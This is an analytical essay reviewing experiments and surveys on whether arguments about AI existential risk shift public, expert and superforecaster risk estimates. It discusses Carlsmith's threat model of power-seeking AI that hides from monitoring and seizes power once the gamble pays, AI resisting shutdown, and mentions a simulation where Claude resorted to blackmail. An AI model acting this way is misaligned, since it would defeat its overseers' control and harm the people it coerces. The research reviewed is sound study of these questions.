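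### Trying to please the researcher

The demand effect is a common objection to persuasion studies, and it has less support than one might expect.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants change their answers to help confirm the researchers' hypothesis. They repeated five well-known political experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, participants chose between news stories labelled with different outlets, and some of them read beforehand that people tend to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. On average, participants who were told the hypothesis didn't confirm it more strongly than those who weren't.

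This was partly because many people weren't paying attention. A large share of those who had read the hypothesis couldn't pick it out of a list later in the survey. When Mummolo and Peterson offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis, some of the experienced survey-takers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave those answers. In an experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points. It made no detectable difference in samples from another survey company. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews later evidence and also concludes that the potential impact is limited.

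Even a small bias from participants' wish to help could matter for the AI Impacts result, because the measured change was very small. Mummolo and Peterson estimated a worst case from the participants who seemed best at guessing hypotheses. These participants showed somewhat larger effects than the others, though the difference could easily be chance. If it were real and came entirely from a wish to help, it would inflate the average effect by 2 or 3 points. That would matter little in most experiments, but it is about twice the 1.3-point rise in the AI Impacts polls. The Observatory's 7-point change is larger than this bias could explain.

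The reassuring evidence also comes mainly from experiments in which people saw one version of the material and answered only afterwards. They had fewer clues to the study's purpose than people in a before-and-after study.

### When facts and reasons matter

Research on conspiracy beliefs provides strong evidence that what an argument says can change people's minds. The music result could mean that people respond to being asked again, or to the general idea of a threat, and hardly at all to an argument's content, but this research suggests that isn't true as a general rule. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, explain why, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with an AI system that argued against it, and rated their confidence again.

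In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, confidence fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. Costello and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time for randomly chosen groups:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| AI told to inform, with no aim of persuading | 11.6 |
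| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |

Removing the facts and reasons eliminated about two thirds of the effect, even though the AI still told people that their theory was false. None of the other changes made a detectable difference. The study could have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so the other versions may not have been equally effective.

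The fifth row also helps test for demand effects. If people had been lowering their ratings to please the researchers, announcing the aim of the conversation should have made the ratings fall further, but they fell slightly less.

The second experiment, with 903 people, had a control group, unlike the Observatory. Some participants talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions, and then rated their conspiracy belief again. Their confidence fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 for those who discussed the belief itself. So about a tenth of the before-and-after change happened without an argument, a far smaller share than McDonald and Hanmer's results would suggest. Asking twice evidently inflates some studies' results more than others, so a researcher can't correct for it with a figure from another topic.

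A single written message produced a fall of 11.8 points, so most of the effect didn't need a conversation. Costello and colleagues also did not find that the AI had less effect on people who had already heard many arguments against their belief. This counts slightly against the idea that arguments work mainly on newcomers, although the arguments these people had heard may not have been good.

The AI had several advantages over Grace and Young's arguments. It replied to each person's own reasons, and a conversation in the standard version ran to more than 1,200 words. It could also cite evidence about past events, while arguments about future AI have to rely much more on reasoning that readers cannot check. Readers might change their estimates only a little after a few general sentences, even if they respond strongly to good reasons.

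The direction of the change also differed. Costello and colleagues gave people objections to something they already believed, and they then believed it less. The closest match in the AI Impacts polls is the first round, where participants estimated a risk, read the case against it, and mostly lowered their estimates.

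## What do randomised experiments with a control group find?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested news headlines about AI on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no headlines. Participants gave their opinions only once, after any reading, so the results avoid the problem McDonald and Hanmer found, where people change an answer partly because they are asked for it again.

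### Five headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments on Prolific in 2024: with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

Each participant outside the control group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about threats to humanity's existence, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same for all three groups.

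Participants then rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure "capability". They later realised that the question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that chance could explain after a correction for the number of tests.

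| Question | Experiment | Scale | Change for existential harms | Change for immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | +0.12* |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31* | +0.14* |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | Not stated | +0.36* |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | Not stated | +0.07* |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | Not stated | −0.42* |
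| Impact | June | 1–10 | Not stated | +0.11* |

The correction matters because the June experiment alone tested 24 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about one test in 20 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The rise of 0.31 no longer passed that threshold after the correction.

The likelihood question is the closest to a risk estimate, but the article's main text gives no figure for how the headlines changed the perceived likelihood of existential harms. Its conclusion that existential stories raise concern is based on the capability ratings. These are a poor substitute, since a person can be sure that AI could become capable of wiping out humanity and still think extinction is very unlikely.

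The existential headlines also raised ratings for immediate harms, which they didn't mention. In February that rise was nearly two thirds as large as the rise for existential harms. So some of the effect may have come from a more negative view of AI in general, which any alarming story might produce, rather than from the argument that AI could cause extinction.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

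Hoes and Gilardi mainly asked whether stories about existential risk distract people from the harms AI already causes. Critics of the AI safety movement often say they do, and that this suits technology companies. If the critics were right, people who read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

Only one result in the table clearly points that way. In May, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce this result. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that "the public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or'".

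### Three full articles

A master's student at the University of Oxford tested whole articles rather than headlines, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles the student had written. All three explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because they escape human control. One article described only the dangers, another emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

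Participants rated the level of existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among those who read the fearful article, 9% chose the top rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the lowest rating was a third as large among readers of the fearful article as in the control group.

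The student also asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within five years and within ten. The groups differed in the same way on those questions, so this is more direct evidence about risk estimates than the headline experiments provide.

The student calls the work "highly imperfect". It was a first experiment of this kind, done in one summer, and it tested many things without firm hypotheses. That is a good reason to doubt its weaker results, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 2% to 9%. If the four groups were equal in size, about 6 people in the control group and about 27 in the fearful group chose the top rating. Chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand experiments.

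The reason the fearful article was most effective is less clear. The student attributes its effect mainly to the fear that participants reported, partly offset by readers finding the article less credible. But people who already think AI is dangerous will probably find any article about it more frightening, so their existing views could partly explain the fear they reported. The study also used only one article for each tone, and the student acknowledges that the three differed in other ways.

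### Eight pages about catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as something that thinks and decides affects how people see it. They found little or no effect. To check that one reading session could change people's views at all, they also gave 97 Americans seven or eight pages about catastrophic risks. These were excerpts from a white paper by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which its Claude model resorted to blackmail.

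Another 718 people read neutral explainers about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The experiment ran from January to May 2026 and excluded anyone with a background in computer science. Severin Field, by contrast, has randomly assigned readings to AI researchers.

Before and after reading, participants rated AI's impact on society on a five-point scale from negative to positive. The average rating fell by 0.40 points among people who read about catastrophe and rose by between 0.05 and 0.13 points in the other groups. Reading about catastrophe therefore left people about half a point more negative than reading the neutral explainers would have. Hou and colleagues report that the change within the catastrophe group was about 147,000 times as likely if the reading had an effect as if it had none.

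On average, the packet did not change people's opinions about whether AI would replace human workers. So its readers didn't give gloomier answers to everything, as they might have if they had only wanted to please the researchers.

Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell by 0.14 steps among people who had just read about catastrophe, and by about 0.7 steps in the control group, who had read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues used different statements after the reading, and the new ones were harder to accept. For instance, participants first considered whether humans may come to rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether humans may become unable to turn it off. Without the control group, the fall of 0.14 steps would look as though the warnings had reassured people.

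The catastrophe group finished about 0.6 steps more worried about losing control than those readers were, but only 0.2 steps more worried than people who had read about language models. One likely reason is that the language model packet included a magazine article on how poorly people understand these models, which it presented as an obstacle to controlling future systems. AI Impacts includes this argument in its list of ten arguments for AI risk. Some of the control group had therefore in effect read a mild version of the case for danger, so comparing the catastrophe group with them understates the catastrophe packet's effect.

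Another flaw is that Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 3 of the 100 people given the catastrophe packet but 38 of the 200 given one version of the language-model packet. If careless readers differ from careful ones in their views of AI, the remaining groups are not quite comparable. This could bias the results a little in either direction, but it is unlikely to produce a gap of half a step.

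### How large are these effects?

A change of 0.3 on a five-point scale is a larger shift than a change of 0.3 on a ten-point scale. Researchers make such results comparable by dividing each change by the standard deviation, which measures how far people's answers typically lie from the average. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations means the average reader gives a higher rating than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

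| Material | Measured change | Approximate effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Five headlines, February | 0.28 on a 1–5 capability scale | 0.23 |
| Five headlines, June | 0.25 on a 1–5 capability scale | 0.21 |
| Five headlines, June | 0.31 on a 1–10 capability scale | 0.1 |
| Fearful article | Top risk rating up from 2% to 9% | 0.7 |
| Packet about catastrophe | 0.5 on a five-step scale of AI's impact | 0.4 |

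The conversions for five-point scales assume a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is typical of such questions. The standard deviation can't be more than about 2, even if half the participants choose each end of the scale, so the headline effects on the five-point scale must be at least 0.12. For the ten-point scale, the size of the groups and the strength of the statistical result imply an effect between 0.08 and 0.12.

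The figure for the fearful article is the least certain. It depends on the assumptions that people's underlying concern follows a bell curve and that the article moved the whole curve upwards without changing its width. Because so few people in the control group chose the top rating, the true effect could be from about 0.3 to 1.1.

Even so, the longer texts appear to have had larger effects than the headlines, as did the longer articles in the Existential Risk Observatory's studies. One would expect this if people respond to arguments, but the experiments asked such different questions that the comparison is only suggestive.

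For comparison, Velez and Nikolovski (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot changed political attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed them by 0.034. The catastrophe packet had about the same effect as the open conversation, and the headlines about extinction had a smaller one.

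Velez and Nikolovski conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate how much chatbots will change political views, because people outside a survey can avoid a persuasive conversation. People can also ignore articles about AI risk. Experiments that test such articles may therefore overstate how much press coverage changes the general public's risk estimates, since most people will never finish an article on the subject. The experiments are less misleading about people in AI safety, who have read a great deal about it. But those people chose to read about it, and they may respond more strongly than participants paid through Prolific.

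### Why a rating isn't a probability

A rise of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10 doesn't necessarily mean that people raised their risk estimates by 3 percentage points, even though it is about 3% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other.

The numbers on a rating scale have no fixed meaning. One person may choose 3 for a risk of 1%, and another may choose it for a risk of 25%. Ratings are also particularly insensitive to changes in small probabilities. Someone whose estimate goes from 0.1% to 5% may reasonably choose the lowest rating both times, although they now think the danger is 50 times as likely, whereas someone who goes from 45% to 55% may move up a whole point.

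In the Observatory's follow-up study, the Economist article and the Fox News video raised risk estimates about equally, but the article raised concern roughly twice as much as the video did. The change in concern was therefore a poor guide to the change in risk estimates.

Reporting effects in standard deviations doesn't solve this problem. Suppose headlines raise risk estimates by 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of those estimates is 25 percentage points, the average rises by 5 points, but if it is 10, the average rises by only 2. This conversion also assumes that headlines move probabilities and ratings by the same number of standard deviations, which nobody has established. In Velez and Nikolovski's results, the open conversation had about 11 times the effect of the hidden persuasion in standard deviations, but about 21 times the effect in percentage points on a yes-or-no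 policy question (21 points against 1). Rounding explains some but not all of that mismatch.

### Concern and action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction are a poor way to win public support for regulating AI. Their organisations include the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public behind policies that reduce AI's dangers. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

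A study in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that most and least motivated them to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

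This doesn't conflict with the experiments on headlines and articles. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't ask anyone for a risk estimate. Their method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme must come last even if all six are persuasive. A parent could be convinced by a warning about extinction and still be more willing to sign a petition about chatbots and children. In the Oxford experiment, the fearful article also raised perceived risk the most, while the hopeful one produced the most support for a federal AI regulator. Chance could explain the hopeful article's lead in support over the other two.

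Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that their argument must seem odd to people in AI safety, many of whom were moved to act by warnings of mortal danger. They suggest that such people are unusually able to face these warnings and remain effective. If they are right, the field's views reflect both exposure to the warnings and the selection of people who respond to them this way.

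## Do AI researchers and superforecasters change their estimates?

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public. Results from AI researchers and superforecasters matter more for explaining why those two groups give lower risk estimates than people who work in AI safety.

### Short readings for AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. The invitation went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two thirds of the participants were academics. About a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

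Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), spent up to five minutes reading a passage, and rated the statements again. One statement was that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and another was that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly. Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

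The survey randomly assigned each person one of four passages. Three were warnings. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the worry about AI systems with the wrong goals. Leopold Aschenbrenner described a vivid scenario set in the near future. An essay by Bill Joy was mostly about the dangers of technologies other than AI. The fourth passage, a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, did not mention extinction and served as the baseline.

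After the reading, people agreed slightly less that the risks are exaggerated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The shifts were similar for all four texts and could be due to chance.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and comparisons between groups that small can miss a sizeable effect. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 22 people in each of two groups, that requires an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations, or one point on a five-point scale. The packet about catastrophe that Hou and colleagues gave to members of the public had an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. A comparison of two of Field's groups would miss an effect of that size roughly three times out of four.

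Asking everyone twice can make the comparison more precise, because lasting differences between people cancel out. The gain depends on the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. With a correlation of 0.8, a good analysis could reliably detect an effect of about 0.5, which is still larger than the effects of the headlines or the catastrophe packet.

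The experiment does provide evidence against larger effects. Before reading, safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the statement that people overstate the risks, and academics averaged 3.3. If a passage had moved the academics' average two thirds of the way towards the safety researchers', the experiment would probably have detected the change.

Agreement with some of the statements had little room to rise. Before reading anything, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought people overstate those risks. Participants also rated their agreement rather than giving probabilities, so the ratings could miss small changes in risk estimates.

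Another 24 people left the survey before the final questions. If they left because the passages annoyed them, the people who stayed were more receptive to the warnings than AI researchers in general, so the results would exaggerate any shift in estimates.

Some participants who stayed were critical. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph, because doing the same for shrinking transistors would eventually predict ones smaller than physics allows. Few members of the public would have that reply ready. Participants liked Russell's passage best, perhaps because machine learning researchers tend to prefer material by other machine learning researchers.

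Field concludes that experts hold one of two coherent worldviews, seeing AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and that people may defend their worldview when a text challenges it. This may be right, but the experiment only weakly supports it, because moderately persuasive readings would probably have produced the same results.

### Do sceptics lack the arguments or reject them?

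The same survey asked participants how well they knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% said they had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

People who knew this term better tended to agree less that people overstate the catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). If there were no real link, a correlation that strong would appear in only one or two of every 100 surveys. But the link is weak, since knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field overstates the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern by calling it strong in the conclusion.

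Similarly, 15% of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were also less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (29% against 41%), but only about 23 people knew it, so chance could easily produce that difference.

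Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between familiarity and concern could also arise because researchers who were already worried sought out the literature.

The safety researchers in the sample make this rival explanation hard to dismiss. They know the terms because of their work, and most of them probably chose that work because they were worried. If they made up 9% of the sample and rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else on a five-point scale, they alone would produce more than half of the correlation, even if familiarity made no difference among academics and engineers.

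Whether people know a term is also a poor measure of whether they have heard the argument. About half the participants agreed that a drive for self-preservation will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, more than twice the share who knew the technical name for the reasoning behind it. Those who agreed without knowing the name may have heard the idea in other words or worked it out themselves.

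The reading experiment tests the unfamiliarity explanation more directly than the correlation does, and it found no clear effect. However, participants spent only five minutes reading one passage, which can teach only a little about AI safety.

### An hour of conversation

Vael Gates exposed AI researchers to the arguments for much longer. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Gates interviewed 97 researchers individually for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to one of two major machine learning conferences. Gates hoped to interest them in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

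Gates asked the researchers about two worries, that an AI might pursue unintended goals and that it might resist being shut off. The researchers were divided over both. Some expected developers to catch such problems in testing or solve them as part of their normal work. Others replied that humans have alignment problems too, which they thought somewhat limited how bad an AI's could be. Seventeen brought up people misusing AI as a greater worry.

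Gates asked some interviewees whether the interview had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. The share among all interviewees was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

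Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers and 82 replied, so drop-out is much less of a problem than usual. Of those who answered, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% reported doing something new at work because of the interview.

These figures are striking for a single conversation, but they can't be converted into a change in risk estimates. Gates didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe before or after the conversation, and the follow-up didn't record the direction of any change. A researcher could report a lasting effect after deciding that worries about AI were more serious than they sounded, after hearing the full case and finding it weak, or after coming to expect very capable AI sooner but seeing no danger in it. Most of the changes were probably towards greater concern, since Gates presented the case for it.

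The answers are also self-reports of attitude change, a method that Graham and Coppock found unreliable. The AI researchers also had to remember what they had believed six months earlier.

Gates argues that the answers are meaningful because they are consistent. The correlation between saying yes during the interview and reporting a lasting effect months later was 0.49, and nobody who had said no later reported a new action at work. Real changes of mind would produce this pattern, but politeness would produce some of it too if the same people told Gates what Gates hoped to hear in both March and August.

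One kind of change in the transcripts doesn't depend on self-report. Thirty researchers said at some point that AI with very general abilities would never exist, but nine of them also estimated when it would. In the four of these transcripts that were checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, so the researchers had apparently revised their view. Most put the date more than 50 years away. Researchers who expected such AI never to arrive were seldom worried about it, so giving it a date may be a step towards a higher risk estimate, but Gates's interviews don't show whether any of them went on to raise their risk estimate.

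About three quarters of the AI researchers interviewed had already heard of AI safety, but whether they had was almost uncorrelated (−0.06) with whether they said they had changed their mind. This offers little support for the idea that arguments work mainly on newcomers. Gates saw a hint that the interview had more lasting effects on people new to the subject, but considered it hard to tell.

Researchers who had heard of AI safety were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, as in Field's survey. So were researchers at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37. These correlations don't show that hearing about AI safety, or working at a higher-ranked university, makes researchers more sympathetic.

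### Superforecasters read a long report

Superforecasters were given a much more detailed argument that AI is dangerous than either group of AI researchers was. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review a report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Twenty-one superforecasters took part in 2022 and 2023.

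Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six gives the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power in ways nobody intended. The superforecasters gave their own probabilities for the same premises:

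| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek unintended power than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
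| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters thought it fairly likely that people would be able to build dangerous AI systems, but very unlikely that those systems would permanently take power from humanity. Their medians for the first three premises of Carlsmith's argument multiply to 42%, twice his own 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%.

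The superforecasters gave the final premise 40%, and a person can reasonably doubt that a future under AI control would be bad. Carlsmith regards whether it would be bad as largely a question of philosophy rather than forecasting. The premise contributes little to the disagreement, because even if the superforecasters had given it 95%, the product of their six medians would still be only 0.5%.

The report itself gives reasons for optimism about the premises they doubted. Carlsmith writes that an AI system seeking power would have to hide from governments, companies and banks that monitor their systems, and that developing new weapons or technology takes laboratories, factories and time. Early failures could be harmful but still containable, and a frightening one might lead to product recalls, new laws or worldwide bans. Carlsmith points out that countries have built fewer nuclear power stations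 after accidents and have avoided human cloning.

But Carlsmith also warns that rapid progress in AI would leave less time to learn from such failures, that cautious developers may lose out to reckless ones, and that a system might behave well for years until seizing power became worth the risk. So the superforecasters read a fairly balanced case. In the AI Impacts polls, people who saw objections beside an argument mostly lowered their estimates, so it isn't obvious that reading Carlsmith's report should raise anyone's estimate.

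It is unknown whether reading the report changed the superforecasters' estimates, because there are no estimates from before they read it. They completed a survey very similar to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which instructs earlier reviewers of the draft to read the report before answering. The superforecasters' 1% estimate could have been 0.1% or 3% beforehand.

The 1% is still useful as a measure of what these readers believed after reading the report. They had studied a careful version of the argument and written reviews of it, and most of them ended up well below its author's estimate. Reading one good report evidently doesn't bring most superforecasters up to 5%, let alone to the figures common in AI safety.

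The superforecasters first worked alone, then joined a shared platform where they could challenge one another. The published medians come from their final answers in May 2023, so they reflect some discussion as well as reading. AI has changed so much since then that the superforecasters may well give different answers today.

They also gave higher estimates on a differently worded question, which allowed another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists by 2070, they estimated a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. They thought AGI by 2070 was only 40% likely, so the overall chance by this route was 2.4%.

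### Reviewers who read the same report

Twelve other people reviewed Carlsmith's draft and published their probabilities, and they disagreed even more. Half put the overall risk at 2% or less. David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave 0.00002%. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave more than 77%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote one of the warnings in Field's experiment, gave 0.5%.

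These people read the same text but gave different estimates, so most of the variation must come from what they already believed and how they judged the arguments. The report may still have changed minds, because a reader who started at 0.1% and one who started at 50% could both have moved up and ended far apart.

In answers to Open Philanthropy, Ben Garfinkel said that the section of Carlsmith's report on why people might use AI systems they know to be unsafe had changed Garfinkel's views the most. Garfinkel thought other sections would have had more effect if earlier drafts and conversations with Carlsmith had not already covered the same points. This is one person's self-report, but it fits the idea that arguments have the most effect when they are new.

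Even so, Garfinkel's overall estimate was 0.4%, and Garfinkel found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. Garfinkel knows the idea well and had discussed it with one of its defenders, but still doubts it. Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain all scepticism, though it may explain why some AI researchers are sceptical.

Carlsmith's own estimate rose after the report. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was above 10% a year later, so the odds had more than doubled. When the superforecasters' reviews arrived, Carlsmith read their arguments for a lower figure and lowered the estimate only slightly. The arguments themselves had little effect, and the disagreement was not much of a surprise because Carlsmith had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider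 the risk lower.

### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

Several people in AI safety think estimates like Carlsmith's are too low because multiplying six moderate probabilities gives a small one. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares describes someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving every step of an argument a probability of about 50%. The conclusion then gets a probability of about 12.5% if the argument is split into three steps and about 1.6% if it is split into six, whatever the argument is about.

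Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that all the earlier steps have come true, which people find hard to do. Suppose a friend warns a restaurant owner that a rival will open across the road, hire away the chef and put the restaurant out of business. Today the owner may think bankruptcy unlikely even if the rival opens and the chef leaves. But if both things happen, the friend evidently understands the situation better than the owner thought, and the owner should consider bankruptcy more likely. Similarly, someone who doubts Carlsmith's early premises should doubt the later ones less when asked to assume that the early ones are true.

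Soares adds that the result depends on which outcome one breaks into requirements. One could instead list what humanity needs to survive until 2070, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these also look moderate, but they multiply to a survival chance of only 22.5%. The forecaster Eli Lifland similarly argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's framing may bias the author, reviewers and readers towards low estimates.

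Carlsmith replies to Soares that some outcomes really do require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then getting hit by lightning during a shark attack. In such cases, multiplying the probabilities should give a low number. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith also says that not splitting a claim into parts can hide how much has to go wrong for it to be true. Carlsmith doesn't think catastrophes that bypass one of the six premises make up as much as half of the risk, so including them would less than double the estimate.

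An appendix to the report makes the argument in three steps instead of six, and Carlsmith's estimate is still about 5%. This is at most mild reassurance that using more steps doesn't lower the estimate, since Carlsmith already knew his six-step result. Soares, a critic, also tried both versions and got 77% from three steps and 69% from six. His estimate fell by 8 percentage points even though he was watching for this effect, so less wary readers' estimates may fall further.

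The superforecasters' answers may show the same thing. Their median estimates for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%. Perhaps they found the risk more plausible when they considered it as a whole. The gap doesn't prove this, because a group's median overall estimate can differ from the product of its medians for each step even if each person's estimates are consistent. Good Judgment used a better test, asking each superforecaster whether multiplying gave a different result from a direct estimate.

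The superforecasters and Carlsmith used the same six steps, so the number of steps alone can't explain why the superforecasters ended up with a lower estimate. Trouble imagining the earlier premises might explain some of the difference. A person who finds an AI takeover absurd today could write 5% for the fifth premise without picturing a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people are struggling to regain control. The format also makes the superforecasters' 1% hard to compare with the average of 20% that members of the public gave after the Existential Risk Observatory's news items, because those participants answered a single question about the next century.

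## What happens to estimates after a talk or a course?

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares asked the audience for a risk estimate before and after the event. Unlike people paid through Prolific, this audience chose to hear the argument, so their estimates may be better evidence about the kind of person who ends up in AI safety.

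### The Harvard book talk

Soares spoke for 13 minutes, joined a moderated conversation for 35 minutes, and then answered questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. That rise of 6.4 percentage points is close to the 6.8 points in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study. But the Harvard audience started much higher, so the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, compared with 1.6 for the Observatory's news items.

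Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look three times as large. These figures are the midpoints of neighbouring answer ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%. If 46 of the 89 people had chosen 40–60% or lower before the talk, two of them moving from 40–60% to 60–80% would have been enough to raise the median by 20 points.

The mean is a better guide, though the wide ranges make it imprecise too. It would rise by 6.4 points if 28 or 29 of the 89 people moved up one 20-point range and nobody else moved.

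People also became more confident in their estimates, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence (correlation 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs, but it's a weak one, because someone who wanted to please the speaker might also report a higher estimate and more confidence. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about three people, but it was already too close to 100% to rise much.

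### Newcomers moved most

Kestin and Soares asked people how familiar they already were with the subject. Those who knew "a little" raised their estimates by 12 points on average. The next two groups, in order of increasing familiarity, raised theirs by 10 and 3 points, and self-described experts lowered theirs by 4.

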